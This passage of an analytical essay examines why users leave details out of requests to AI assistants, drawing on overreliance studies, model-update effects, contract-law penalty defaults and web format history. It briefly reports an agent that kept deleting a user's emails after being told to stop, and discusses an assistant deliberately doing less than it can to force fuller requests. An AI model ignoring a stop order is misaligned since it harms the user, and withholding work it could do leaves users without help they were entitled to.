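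and with enough experience their estimate will approach this figure instead of *a*. The table shows the result when the assistant really gets 80% of airports right.

| Wrong guesses the traveller notices | Guesses that seem right | What the traveller ends up doing |
|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | Names the airport again |
| Half | 90% | Names the airport again |
| A quarter | 95% | Keeps leaving it out |
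| One in ten | 98% | Keeps leaving it out |

A traveller's habit of making short requests changes when they notice 37.5% of the assistant's mistakes. A traveller who notices fewer will keep losing 2.5 minutes per booking, and more experience will only make them more confident in the habit.

Even an attentive person can take a long time to discover a missing detail that matters only occasionally. Yang and colleagues calculate how many outputs a developer would have to inspect to find one. The chance that an output reveals the problem is the product of three probabilities: that the requirement applies, that the model misses it, and that the developer notices. If a requirement applies to 20% of requests, the model misses it half the time, and the developer always notices, each output has a 10% chance of revealing the problem. The developer then needs to read 29 outputs to have a 95% chance of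 seeing it. If they notice only a quarter of the failures, the number rises to 119.

How much people notice also depends on how carefully they look, and they may look less carefully when they consider the assistant reliable.

### Do people check a better AI less?

Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested this with 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided which candidates to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had measured each person's ability, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. He randomly gave recruiters either no AI or recommendations from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, right about 85% of the time, or nearly perfect. Recruiters with an AI knew how accurate it was supposed to be, and all recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20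 for better decisions.

For the first 12 applications, recruiters learned after each decision whether it was correct. They got no feedback on the remaining 32, which provided the main results, so they could notice a mistake only if they caught it while reading.

Recruiters spent about 20 seconds on each application when they had no AI or the 85% AI, and about 30 seconds when they had the 75% AI. They followed the 85% AI's recommendations 74% of the time, compared with 53% for the 75% AI. The other measure of effort, how many times recruiters clicked to open sections of an application, didn't differ significantly between the two AI groups.

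The extra care shrank as the task went on. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent 12 seconds longer than the no-AI group on the first half of the scored applications and 8 seconds longer on the second. Their accuracy hardly changed, so they may have become more efficient as well as more tired.

Dell'Acqua concludes that the better AI led to worse decisions, but the evidence for this is weak. Recruiters with the 75% AI made the right decision only about one percentage point more often than those with the better AI, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). They also did better on a second measure that gave more credit for confident correct answers, but that difference was only borderline significant (*p* = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a later summary of the experiment, calls the results "clear and striking", which is too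 strong for the accuracy result.

Collins (2024) raises a more basic objection in *Human-AI collaboration*. Recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI were right only about 74% of the time, so they would have done much better by accepting every recommendation unread. They overruled the AI too often or in the wrong cases. Collins also points out that the two descriptions of the AI differed in wording ("very well" versus "well") as well as in the percentage, and either difference could have changed how recruiters behaved. He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, but is more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

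The experiment therefore supports only the claim that people spend less time checking an AI they believe to be better. It measured how carefully people read recommendations, whereas our traveller is deciding how much to write. The two are connected because a user who checks less will notice fewer mistakes, and so has less reason to write more.

This can make a more accurate assistant worse for its user. Suppose one assistant gets 75% of airports right and the traveller notices 60% of its mistakes. Its guesses seem right 85% of the time, so the traveller names the airport, and the expected time lost is 1.5 minutes. A second assistant gets 85% right, but the traveller checks less carefully and notices only 30% of its mistakes. Its guesses seem right 95.5% of the time, so the traveller leaves the airport out, and the expected time lost doubles to 3 minutes. This reversal happens only if the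 traveller's attention falls steeply. If the traveller still noticed 60% of the second assistant's mistakes, its guesses would seem right 91% of the time, and the traveller would still name the airport.

Dell'Acqua's paper includes a mathematical model with a similar reversal. In it, a person can either make an effort and decide correctly, or rely on the machine's signal. They make the effort only when the signal leaves enough doubt. They are always right with a useless machine, because they always make the effort, and with a perfect one, because they can rely on its signal without any effort. In between, they sometimes rely on a wrong signal, so a more accurate machine can lead to less accurate decisions.

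The person in that model knows how accurate the machine is and accepts some errors because the effort saved is worth more to them. Only an employer who cares solely about accuracy loses out. The traveller also saves effort and suffers the errors, but would choose differently if they knew the real accuracy.

### When an update breaks a habit

Even a user who has correctly estimated an assistant's accuracy can become overconfident if the developer replaces the model. To measure how updates affect accuracy on unstated requirements, Yang and colleagues compared three 2024 versions of GPT-4o and three versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They gave each version the same prompts and recorded how its accuracy on each requirement had changed from earlier versions in the same family.

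Most results stayed about the same or improved, but accuracy fell in 22.9% of cases. When the researchers repeated the test with health advice and lesson plans, falls of more than 20% were again almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones (4.3% compared with 2.3%). The update that made GPT-4o's text less skimmable also made the model 14% less likely to mention customer support in product descriptions when the prompt didn't ask for it.

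Yang and colleagues' explanation is that newer versions tend to follow instructions better, which helps with whatever the user has stated. Without instructions, a model falls back on its default behaviour, which can change in any direction.

An update can therefore improve a model's average accuracy and still harm people who rely on a particular guess. Suppose the old version got 96% of airports and 70% of seats right, and the new one gets 80% of airports and 98% of seats right. The average rises from 83% to 89%, but a traveller who was right to leave out the airport before the update now loses 2.5 minutes per booking.

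A long record of success makes this harder to notice. Suppose the assistant has guessed the right airport in 48 of a traveller's 50 bookings when the update arrives, and the traveller revises their estimate of its accuracy with the formula used earlier. With one guess in five now wrong, the estimate will take about eight bookings to fall below 0.925. After 480 correct guesses in 500, it would take about 134, and the traveller would lose more than five and a half hours in total. Few people book that many flights, but someone who requests a report every working day would build up a record that long in about two years. People who give more weight to recent experience would adapt sooner.

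Guesses can also change without an update, because they depend on the rest of the prompt. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on unstated requirements varied more than twice as much across prompts as accuracy on stated ones. When they excluded requirements that conflict with others, the spread fell to 0.8 percentage points for stated requirements but stayed above 7 for unstated ones. One of the unstable requirements was to include safety advice for people travelling alone. A user might get that advice every time, add an unrelated rule about hotels, and stop getting it.

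The researchers ran these tests on prompts they had assembled and didn't observe users. Yang and colleagues think underspecification matters less to ordinary users than to developers, since most people write a prompt once and need only one satisfactory answer. That reasoning is sound for a chat about holiday plans, but it applies less well to someone whose agent carries out the same short request every week, because that person needs one prompt to keep working, much as a developer does.

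Developers can protect themselves by keeping a list of everything they want, stated or not, and testing all of it whenever the model changes. They can then add to the prompt whatever the new version no longer does without being told. An ordinary user probably won't go that far but could restate the few details where a mistake would be serious.

### Larger tasks leave more to guess

People are also handing larger tasks to AI agents. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. In December 2025, 2.1% of active users with individual accounts sent at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more. About half a year later, 25.6% did. The share who sent at least one request for an hour or more of work rose from 35.4% in December to 70.2% in May.

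A language model estimated these times from the text of the conversations. On 1,000 programming puzzles, its estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers, which is enough to detect a large trend but not to time a particular task. The figures come from a 0.1% sample of individual users who let OpenAI train on their data. They count people who sent at least one large request in a month, so the share could rise partly because users sent more requests of every kind. Codex also gained many new users over the period, who may have had different work.

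A larger task usually leaves more details unstated. Suppose the assistant guesses each unstated detail correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others. It will get everything right on about 90% of tasks with five such details, but on only about 45% of tasks with 40. Someone who learned to trust the assistant on small tasks could easily expect too much of it on large ones, even though it guesses each detail as well as before.

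A single wrong guess can also waste more time, because the agent may build hours of further work on it. Suppose a wrong guess loses the user a full working day, or 480 minutes, instead of 20. With a guessing accuracy of 0.80, leaving the detail out now loses an average of 71.5 minutes per request, nearly 29 times as much as before. Yet the perceived accuracy at which the user stops stating the detail rises only from 0.925 to 0.949. A user who estimates the accuracy at 0.95 would leave the detail out in both cases, and could not tell from their own calculation that the same misjudgement now wastes far more time.

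If an agent gets wrong a task that would take a person eight hours, it may be able to redo the work in minutes while the user does something else. The user still loses the time they spend reviewing the result, finding the mistake and waiting for a new version, and has to deal with any harm done in the meantime. These losses tend to grow with the size of the task, but not necessarily in proportion.

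Users who delegate large tasks may also pay less attention to each mistake. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of users run three or more Codex agents at once at some point each week. The study doesn't measure how carefully they check the results, but someone dividing their time between several agents probably reads each one's work less closely than someone waiting for a single answer.

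Users aren't necessarily specifying less, since a request for a day's work may come with a detailed plan. The share of active users who invoked at least one skill, a reusable set of instructions and tools, rose from 5.4% at the beginning of March 2026 to 26.6% in June. Some skills come with the product and don't reflect an individual's wishes, while others contain a team's standards or a user's preferences. Johnston and colleagues measured the size of tasks but not how many details users left out, so their figures show that the stakes have risen but not whether users are giving correspondingly more detail.

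### When a short request is still the better choice

Users have less reason to state a detail when they can see a mistake and fix it quickly. Suppose the assistant guesses the right airport 80% of the time, and the traveller always checks the confirmation and can change the airport in one minute. Stating the airport takes 33 seconds, while leaving it out takes an average of 12 seconds in corrections. Leaving it out saves 21 seconds on average, so the traveller would still do so after learning the assistant's real accuracy.

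At that accuracy, short requests save time overall as long as the user loses less than three minutes and 20 seconds per wrong guess on average. A traveller who loses the full 20 minutes whenever they miss a wrong airport must catch about 88% of wrong airports for short requests to save time.

Programming often meets these conditions. Johnston and colleagues say people can check an AI's output comparatively easily in software, and a programmer who dislikes a change can usually restore the earlier version. The first message in a Codex conversation is more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for over an hour's work, which suggests that users start with a broad request and then make smaller corrections. Short requests seem to suit this way of working, because specifying everything in advance would be unnecessary work if seeing a first version makes the missing details obvious.

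Checking also takes time. The traveller who saves 21 seconds by leaving out the airport loses that time again if they spend an extra 30 seconds studying the confirmation. Short requests are most useful when the user would look at the result anyway, as with a picture or a short piece of text.

A user can also notice a mistake too late to stop it if the assistant acts faster than they can respond. Yue saw that her agent was deleting emails and told it to stop, but it carried on until she reached her computer. If the agent had only listed the emails it proposed to delete, the same misjudgement would have been harmless.

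Some details, such as a non-refundable fare, are hard to check and hard to undo. After years of short, successful requests for seats and departure times, the traveller would have no practice in spotting such details.

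## What is a penalty default, and has withholding a convenient default worked?

When two parties dispute something their contract doesn't mention, a court has to decide what their silence means. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres, a law professor, and Robert Gertner, an economist, proposed that courts sometimes decide this in a way the parties would dislike, so that people writing later contracts will state what they want. They called such a rule a penalty default. In *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale* (1999), Adler counted more than a hundred articles that had quoted the term.

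Ayres and Gertner distinguish defaults from mandatory rules. Under the commercial code that governs sales of goods in nearly every American state, a merchant who sells a lawnmower promises by default that it is fit for ordinary use, but the contract can say otherwise. The duty of buyer and seller to act in good faith is mandatory, because no contract can remove it. A mandatory rule can protect people who would otherwise sign something harmful, but it gives them no reason to spell out what they want, since doing so wouldn't change the rule.

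At the time, most legal writers thought a court should fill a gap in a contract with whatever the parties would have wanted if they had discussed it. Craswell (1998), in *Contract Law*, a survey of the field, gives two economic arguments for this view. First, some events are so unlikely that nobody would bother to write a term for them, so the parties need the court to supply a good one. Second, when writing a term is possible but takes effort, a default that matches what the parties would have written saves them that effort.

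A court can apply the "would have wanted" rule in two ways. It can tailor the term to the parties, for example by working out a reasonable price for their particular deal. Or it can apply the same term to everyone, which gives a majoritarian default if the term is the one most people want. Tailoring should produce a better fit, but Craswell points out that it usually relies on vague standards, which make lawsuits more expensive, let courts make mistakes, and leave the parties unsure which term applies to them.

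Even when one default applies to everyone, the most popular term isn't always the best choice. Suppose 60 pairs of traders want term A and 40 want term B. Writing their own term costs each of the 60 pairs $1 and each of the 40 pairs $5, perhaps because the 40 deal in smaller amounts and have no lawyer. If A is the default, the 40 pairs spend a total of $200 to replace it, compared with $60 for the 60 pairs if B is the default.

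Ayres and Gertner mainly object that the "would have wanted" view assumes people leave gaps only because filling them takes effort. Sometimes one party keeps quiet because the other would charge more if it knew the truth, and sometimes both parties leave the work to a publicly funded court. In either case, a court that supplies the term the parties would have wanted makes it easier for people to stay silent.

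Missing prices and quantities in sales contracts show the difference. If a contract doesn't give a price, an American court will generally fill in a reasonable one, often based on the market. If it doesn't give a quantity, the court will generally refuse to enforce it, so the default quantity is in effect zero. A judge can't learn from the market how many lawnmowers a shop meant to order, but the shop knows and can easily write the number down.

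A default can also penalize only the party who knows the law. When a house buyer puts down a deposit and then backs out, the seller and the estate agent may both claim the money. The agent deals with such contracts all the time, while the seller may sign one or two in a lifetime. If the default gives everything to the seller, an agent who wants a share has to put it in the contract, and the seller learns that the split is negotiable.

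### *Hadley v. Baxendale* in numbers

The best-known example comes from an English case of 1854. Hadley ran a mill that stopped when its crankshaft broke. He hired Baxendale's firm to carry the broken shaft to a manufacturer, who needed it as a model for a new one. The delivery was late, the mill stood idle for five more days, and Hadley sued for his lost profits. The court refused to award them because a carrier couldn't have foreseen that a late shaft would stop the mill. Under the rule named after Hadley, a person can't recover an unusually large loss unless the other party knew about the risk when they made the contract.

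Economists usually treat the rule as a cap on damages, set at what an ordinary customer would lose. Suppose ten shippers each send a parcel, and each parcel has a 10% chance of arriving late. A precaution costing 30 would prevent the delay. Nine shippers would lose 100 from a delay and one would lose 1,000, but the carrier can't tell them apart. Telling the carrier and arranging special terms costs a shipper 10. Competition keeps the carrier's price equal to its expected costs, which here exclude the ordinary cost of transport.

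If the carrier is liable for every loss, it expects to pay out 10 for each low-loss parcel and 100 for the high-loss one, an average of 19. Precautions would cost 30 per parcel, so the carrier takes none and charges everyone 19. If the high-loss shipper identified itself, the carrier would take the precaution and charge it 30, and speaking up would cost another 10. The shipper therefore stays silent, pays 19 and collects the full 1,000 if the parcel is late. The other nine also stay silent, because proving that they have little to lose would lower their price to 10 but bring their total to 20 with the cost of speaking.

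Now suppose the carrier's liability stops at 100 unless the shipper arranges otherwise. The carrier expects to pay out 10 for every silent shipper, so it charges 10. The high-loss shipper would still have a 10% chance of an uncompensated loss of 900. Staying silent therefore costs it 100 on average, while speaking up costs 40, so it speaks up and the carrier takes the precaution.

| Expected cost | Full liability | Liability capped at 100 |
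|---|---|---|
| Each low-loss shipper | 19 | 10 |
| The high-loss shipper | 19 | 40 |
| All ten together | 190 | 130 |

The cap saves 60 in total, because it prevents an expected loss of 100 at a cost of 30 for the precaution and 10 for the conversation. But the high-loss shipper pays 21 more than under full liability, where the other nine shippers unknowingly covered most of its risk.

Parcel companies write a similar rule into their own contracts. UPS and FedEx generally limit their liability to $100 per package unless the sender declares a higher value and pays extra.

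### When a cap makes things worse

The result depends on how many people have to speak. Geis (2005), in *Empirically Assessing Hadley v. Baxendale*, explains that the cap tends to work well when most customers have little to lose and a few have a lot. If the example is reversed, with nine shippers who would lose 1,000 and one who would lose 100, nine have to speak under the cap and the total is 370. Under full liability, the carrier protects parcels unless told not to, so only the low-loss shipper speaks and the total is 290.

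Bebchuk and Shavell, two economists whose 1991 model Adler summarizes, identified another problem, which is that speaking up can be worthwhile for the person who does it but wasteful overall. In the earlier example of nine low-loss shippers and one high-loss shipper, if a delay would instead cost the high-loss shipper 3,000, the average expected loss becomes 39. A fully liable carrier then spends 30 on every parcel, and the ten shippers pay 300 in total. The table shows what happens under the cap as speaking up becomes more expensive.

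| Cost of speaking up | What the high-loss shipper does | Total under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Speaks | 145 |
| 200 | Speaks | 320 |
| 300 | Stays silent | 390 |

At 200, the shipper speaks because speaking costs 230 and silence would cost 300 on average. But the group would have done better under full liability, where the parcel was protected even if the shipper said nothing. At 300, the cap is even worse because the shipper goes unprotected and the carrier learns nothing.

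Lawmakers also have to choose the level of the cap. In a 2006 Florida State University Law Review symposium on default rules, Bar-Gill calculated the best level for a market with many kinds of buyer. When buyers can easily tell the carrier about their potential losses, the best cap is well above the average buyer's loss. If the cap were set at the average, many buyers with slightly larger losses would have to either speak up or go partly uncovered, and the carrier gains little from learning that someone would lose 210 rather than 190.

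### Why a shipper might still keep quiet

In the Hadley example, the high-loss shipper gains nothing by keeping quiet about its potential loss and accepting the cap. Adler argues that this is true only in a model where a late parcel always causes the same loss. In practice, Hadley might have had a mechanic who could restart the mill before the new shaft arrived. Some shippers are more likely than others to suffer any loss, and a carrier that learns who they are will charge them more even for ordinary cover.

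Adler gives an example in which a failed delivery has a 60% chance of costing an ordinary shipper $100 and a 90% chance of costing a high-value shipper $200. Suppose one delivery in ten fails, nine shippers in ten are ordinary, damages are capped at $100, and telling the carrier about a high-value shipment is free. The carrier expects to pay out $6 per delivery for an ordinary shipper and $9 for a high-value shipper who doesn't speak up. Since it can't tell them apart, it charges both $6.30.

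A high-value shipper who stays silent pays that $6.30 and bears an expected $9 of uncovered losses, for a total of $15.30. Its full expected loss is $18, so silence saves it $2.70, which the ordinary shippers pay for. Now suppose a precaution costing $17 would make delivery certain. The precaution is worth taking, since it costs less than the $18 expected loss it would prevent. But the shipper would pay $17 if it spoke up, instead of $15.30, so it stays silent even though speaking is free.

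Sometimes only some of the high-value shippers speak. If the precaution costs $15.20 and ten of a hundred shippers are high-value, four will speak and six will stay silent. Each one that speaks makes the silent group look safer, which lowers that group's price and makes silence more attractive to the rest. Adler thinks a lawmaker could rarely collect enough information to predict such a result.

Shippers have another reason to keep quiet when the carrier is more powerful. In the original example, the high-loss shipper spends 10 on explaining its situation. If it has no other carrier to turn to, the carrier can charge it up to 100 for a precaution that costs 30, because the shipper would lose 100 on average without it. Speaking up could therefore cost the shipper 110, compared with an average of 100 for staying silent. Adler notes that several earlier papers, including one by Ayres and Gertner,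 had analysed this danger.

Ayres and Gertner's reply to Adler in the same volume of the *Stanford Law Review*, *Majoritarian vs. Minoritarian Defaults* (1999), defends defaults that only a minority would choose. Adler agrees with them that a penalty default can be the best rule in principle, and objects mainly to the idea that lawmakers can easily tell when it is. With his figures, the discount for silence changes the outcome only if the precaution costs between about $15 and $18. If it costs $10, all the high-value shippers speak up.

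### Does contract law contain any penalty defaults?

Eric Posner's *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law* (2006) rejects every proposed example of a penalty default, including the best known. The numbers above show why someone might doubt that even the Hadley rule is a penalty default. Nine of the ten shippers would choose the cap themselves, because it covers everything they could lose at the lowest price. Judged by what most people want, the cap is a majoritarian default that also makes the tenth shipper speak up.

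Ayres answered in the same symposium with *Ya-Huh: There Are and Should Be Penalty Defaults*. The rule on missing quantities is harder to explain as a majoritarian default, because nobody signs a contract to buy nothing. A sceptic could still say that people who haven't agreed on a quantity usually haven't finished negotiating, and wouldn't yet want a court to hold them to anything.

Much of this argument is about terminology. The cap gives the high-loss shipper a reason to speak up, whether or not the other nine like the rule or the judges of 1854 intended that effect. For someone designing a new default, it is more useful to know how many people will speak up.

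The economist Eric Maskin, another contributor to the symposium, set aside what the law is and asked whether penalty defaults are sound in theory. Ayres read him as claiming that they aren't efficient. Bebchuk and Shavell's results show that there is no general answer, because the same cap can save or waste money depending on the cost of speaking.

### Defaults that people never leave

A penalty default works only if people depart from it. In *On the Stickiness of Default Rules*, also from the Florida State University Law Review symposium, Ben-Shahar and Pottow argue that people may keep a default they dislike, even when changing it would take little effort, because proposing an unusual term can make the other side suspicious. For example, a shipper may not ask for special cover against delay for fear that the carrier will wonder what is wrong with the parcel.

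People also stay with defaults when they have no one to offend. Drivers in Pennsylvania and New Jersey could buy car insurance with a full right to sue after an accident, or pay less for a limited right. The default was the full right in Pennsylvania and the limited right in New Jersey. *Default Pull*, a paper on how defaults affect preferences, reports that 75% of Pennsylvanians paid for the full right, compared with 20% of people in New Jersey. If drivers in the two states had similar preferences, the default determined the choice for about 55 in every 100.

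One explanation is that people treat the default as something they already own, and dislike losing it more than they would enjoy gaining it. *Default Pull* describes an experiment in which law students advising clients on hypothetical contracts were drawn to the default terms too, so some legal training doesn't seem to remove the effect.

Hadley's rule also depends on shippers knowing about it. A shipper who wrongly believes the carrier will pay for everything has no reason to speak, and discovers the cap only after the loss. In the version of the example where the high-loss shipper would lose 3,000 and speaking costs 25, the cap lowers the total from 300 to 145 if that shipper knows about it, but raises it to 390 if not. On average, the cap gives a lower total than full liability only if more than about 37% of such shippers know about it.

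Craswell adds that even people who know the rule may forget to change it, which leaves them with a term that lawmakers chose partly because it was undesirable. Lawmakers can also find it hard to predict which side will know more, and a penalty on the wrong side gives the uninformed party a reason to speak about something it doesn't understand.

People can also leave a default too easily. Credit Slips' *When Nudges Fail* (2013) contrasts penalty defaults, which the parties are supposed to replace, with policy defaults, which lawmakers hope most people will keep because they suit most people. Since 2010, for example, American banks have needed a customer's consent before charging overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and everyday card payments. Banks that earned a lot from those fees pressed customers to agree, and many did.

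Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021) call such defaults "slippery". They argue that the main obstacle to choosing well is often the work of finding out which option is better, and that people who skip this work may leave a default without knowing what they are giving up. People faced with a penalty default may therefore state a preference they haven't thought through. If a form won't go through until the customer ticks a box, some customers will tick any box to reach the next page.

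### What the evidence shows

Researchers have rarely tested any of this with data. Geis cites a review of more than 500 law journals that found only 27 empirical articles on contracts published between 1985 and 2000. Eric Posner argued in 2003 that lawmakers could never measure what they need to know, such as how much each buyer stands to lose, and couldn't add up all the effects even if they did. Ayres replied the same year, in *Valuing Modern Contract Scholarship*, that lawmakers can often tell which problem matters most in a given setting, and don't need to measure everything.

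Geis took up Posner's challenge using two marketing researchers' measurements of how much people were willing to pay for a can of Coca-Cola, a slice of pound cake and an ergonomic pen. Geis used these figures to estimate how much buyers' potential losses vary, then ran computer simulations with many possible values for the unmeasured quantities, such as the cost of speaking up. The Hadley rule did better than full liability in all three markets.

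In the simulations, the advantage disappeared if high-value buyers were much more likely than other buyers to suffer a loss, which is Adler's objection. It also disappeared if speaking up cost high-value buyers far more than it cost others, or if low-value buyers got most of the benefit from better-targeted precautions. Geis assumed perfect competition among sellers throughout.

The study shows that the theory's requirements can hold for plausible spreads of buyers, which the theory alone could not show. But the buyers were simulated, so no real person faced a cap and decided whether to speak. The simulated buyers knew the rule and compared costs correctly, and the insurance figures suggest that real people often don't. The product was also a can of Coca-Cola, for which few people worry much about consequential damages.

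Some regulators have tried the idea on companies. Karkkainen, writing in the same Florida State University Law Review symposium, describes "regulatory penalty defaults", which apply only if a company fails to make a satisfactory arrangement of its own. This gives the company a reason to reveal what it knows about its pollution and how to reduce it.

California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, shows that a penalty default draws out little information when people can satisfy it with something cheap and vague. A business must warn people before exposing them to any of a long list of chemicals, unless it can show that the exposure is too low to matter. This gives companies a reason to measure exposures and reduce them, and some have changed their products to avoid having to warn. But a warning sign costs very little and an unnecessary one carries no fine, so many businesses put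 up a sign without measuring anything. The public now learns almost nothing about the actual risk from the signs in car parks, hotels and coffee shops.

### Making a legislature say what it wants

Courts fill gaps in statutes as well as contracts. Einer Elhauge, a law professor at Harvard, argued in *Preference-Eliciting Statutory Default Rules* (2002) that when judges can't tell what a legislature wants, they should sometimes choose the reading most likely to make it respond, even if the legislature probably doesn't favour that reading.

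The argument depends on who can get a mistake corrected. American courts traditionally read unclear criminal laws in favour of the defendant. Suppose a court thinks there is a 60% chance that the legislature wants a law to cover certain conduct. If the court reads the law broadly and is wrong, the mistake hurts convicted criminals, and the legislature might correct it only 10% of the time. If the court reads the law narrowly and is wrong, prosecutors will complain, and the legislature might correct the mistake 80% of the time.

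With these figures, the broad reading leads to the law the legislature wants 64% of the time and the narrow reading 88% of the time, even though the broad one is the better guess. But under the narrow reading, the law is more likely to be wrong until the legislature acts. Elhauge therefore recommends this approach only where one reading is much more likely than the other to draw a response and a temporary mistake isn't too harmful.

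The Supreme Court did something very similar in *McNally v. United States* (1987). Prosecutors had been using the federal mail fraud law to convict corrupt officials who hadn't taken any money or property from the public. The Court ruled that the law covered only money and property, and wrote that if Congress wanted to go further, "it must speak more clearly than it has".

Congress responded to the narrow reading about 17 months later, in 1988, but its response wasn't very clear. In one 28-word sentence, it extended the law to schemes that deprive someone of "the intangible right of honest services". It didn't define honest services, and courts spent the next two decades disagreeing about what the phrase meant. In 2010, the Supreme Court limited it to bribes and kickbacks.

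### Strict and forgiving formats on the web

Computer networks have provided a much larger test of whether refusing to guess makes people more precise. In 1980, Jon Postel, who edited many of the internet's early standards, advised programmers to "be conservative in what you do, be liberal in what you accept from others". He meant that a program should follow the rules carefully when it sends a message, but try to make sense of incoming messages that break them. This advice, which became known as the robustness principle, helped early networks work together when their software was new and full of mistakes.

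Martin Thomson and David Schinazi describe the long-term effect in RFC 9413, *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (2023), a document in the internet's official series. When a program sends messages with a small mistake and the receiving programs work around it, the sending program's developers never find out. Other developers copy the mistake or come to depend on it, and eventually every new receiving program has to handle it too, or it will fail on messages that existing programs can read. Thomson and Schinazi recommend that programs reject faulty messages early, while the senders can still fix them, and that developers keep maintaining the standard.

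The same thing happened with web pages. Early browsers displayed almost anything, including pages with tags missing or in the wrong order, and authors published a page if it looked right in their browser. Each browser repaired mistakes in its own way, so a page that looked fine in one could be unreadable in another.

The World Wide Web Consortium, which then set the standards for web pages, tried to end this with XML, a strict format for all kinds of documents, published in 1998. When a program finds a serious error in an XML document, such as a missing closing tag, it must report the error and stop normal processing. In 2000, the consortium published XHTML, which applied XML's rules to HTML, the web's page format. An author who left out a closing tag would see an error message instead of the page and would have to fix the mistake.

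In practice, most authors never saw that message. Internet Explorer, by far the most popular browser at the time, couldn't display pages sent as true XHTML until 2011. Authors therefore sent their XHTML pages as ordinary HTML, and browsers repaired the errors as before. Many pages presented as XHTML broke its rules without their authors knowing.

Competition made it hard for any one browser to become strict. If 5% of web pages contain an error, a strict browser fails on one page in 20, while a forgiving one displays them all. A visitor who sees an error message is likely to blame the browser and try another. The penalty falls mostly on the visitor, who can't fix the page, rather than on the author, who tested it in a forgiving browser and may never hear about the problem.

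The carriers in the Hadley example don't have this problem. A carrier that offered full cover to everyone at 19 would attract only the high-loss shippers, since the others can pay 10 elsewhere. It would pay out an average of 100 per parcel and soon go out of business. But a forgiving browser attracts everybody, and its developers only have to write the repair code once, so a strict competitor loses users without gaining anything. The maker of an AI assistant is in much the same position as that strict competitor if users can easily switch to an assistant that guesses.

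In 2004, people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera formed a group to keep developing ordinary HTML. Their standard, which became HTML5, specified exactly how browsers should repair each kind of mistake, so that they would all show a faulty page the same way. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web and directed the consortium, wrote in 2006 that trying to move the world to XML all at once hadn't worked. The consortium stopped work on the next version of XHTML in 2009. Authors still make mistakes in their HTML, but they can now expect browsers to interpret them consistently.

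## Could an assistant get users to specify by declining to guess?

An assistant could apply a penalty default by doing less than it is able to whenever a request leaves something out. The user would get a thin result, or none, which would give them a reason to write more next time. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether users' later requests become more complete after an AI assistant withholds a guess it could have made. But several similar studies suggest which versions of this approach might work, and some AI models have become more literal for other reasons.

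OpenAI's stated policy is nearly the reverse. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on whether models follow their developers' rules, quotes OpenAI's rules on clarifying questions. Under these rules, the assistant should weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the time a question would take. It should usually attempt the task and tell the user what further information would help, unless a mistake would do too much harm or the request is too unclear.

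### Four ways to hold back

Suppose our traveller writes "book me a flight to Boston on Friday" and says nothing about refunds. From the mildest response to the most severe, an assistant that declined to guess could:

1. do the literal minimum, and book the cheapest Friday flight to Boston with no extras
2. return a draft booking with a blank marked "refundable?"
3. stop, and say that it needs to know whether the ticket must be refundable
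4. stop, and say only that the request is incomplete

Any of these can draw out a detail only if the user knows the detail, knows that it matters, and can state it easily. A traveller whose meeting has no fixed time can't supply a departure time, however severe the penalty for omitting it. One who wants a flight that is "not too early" may struggle to turn that preference into a rule.

The four responses differ most in whether they tell the user that the detail matters. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* notes that users can rarely tell what information a model lacks, so a penalty that relies on them to work it out will often fail.

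| Response | Does the user learn which detail is missing? | What the user has to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Literal minimum | Only if the result makes it obvious | Notice the problem and change the booking |
| Draft with marked gaps | Yes | Fill in the blanks |
| Stop that names the detail | Yes | Supply it and wait |
| Stop that doesn't name it | No | Work out what is missing |

If the assistant did only what was literally asked, the traveller would see a five o'clock departure on the confirmation but could easily overlook a non-refundable fare. A literal assistant also can't avoid guessing. Every flight has a departure time, so the assistant has to choose one, and choosing the cheapest flight assumes that the traveller cares most about price. Adding nothing is easier in other kinds of work. A literal coding agent asked for a login page could build one with no way to reset a forgotten password.

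An assistant has to notice a missing detail before it can name it. The research agents that Wen and colleagues tested mostly didn't notice, and when they did, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may overlook milder gaps, where a plausible reading is easy to find. A reading that seems plausible to the agent can still be wrong for the user.

An assistant that notices a gap can ask about it, so stopping and naming the gap has little advantage over an ordinary question. Doing the literal minimum is the only one of the four responses that could work on gaps the assistant never notices, because it only requires the assistant to add as little as possible. But users can also miss its failures most easily.

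*Never the Number* (2026) describes a system that avoids the problem of noticing what a request leaves out. It is meant for answers that people will take as fact, and it answers only questions that fit templates written by someone who knows the data. Each template has slots, such as a period or a region, and if the user leaves any empty, the software lists them. It also restates the request in words the user might have used with a colleague, so that they can check it. This is the closest existing design to an assistant that stops and names the missing detail. It suits questions about a database, where someone can list the slots in advance, but nobody could list every slot in "write me a speech for my sister's wedding".

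### What children learn from a listener who won't guess

Psychologists have compared responses like these in experiments with young children, who mostly learned more from specific responses than from vague ones. *How children learn to produce appropriate referring expressions in narratives* (Carmiol, Matthews and Rodríguez-Villagra, 2018) reviews several of these studies. In 1985, Robinson and Robinson found that five-year-olds gave more informative descriptions on later turns if their listener had asked once for clarification. In a 2012 study, two- and four-year-olds who had to ask an adult for a particular sticker learned to describe stickers faster when the adult responded to a vague request with "Do you need the dad or the boy?" than with "Who do you need?" Children can tell from the first question which detail was missing, much as users could if an assistant stopped and named the detail,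 whereas the second shows only that the listener can't choose.

In an earlier sticker experiment, *How Toddlers and Preschoolers Learn to Uniquely Identify Referents for Others* (Matthews, Lieven and Tomasello, 2007) compared four kinds of training in 224 children aged roughly two and a half to four and a half. Some children asked an adult for stickers, some responded to an adult's requests, some watched two adults, and some only heard good descriptions. All four groups improved, but the children who asked for stickers and got a response improved most.

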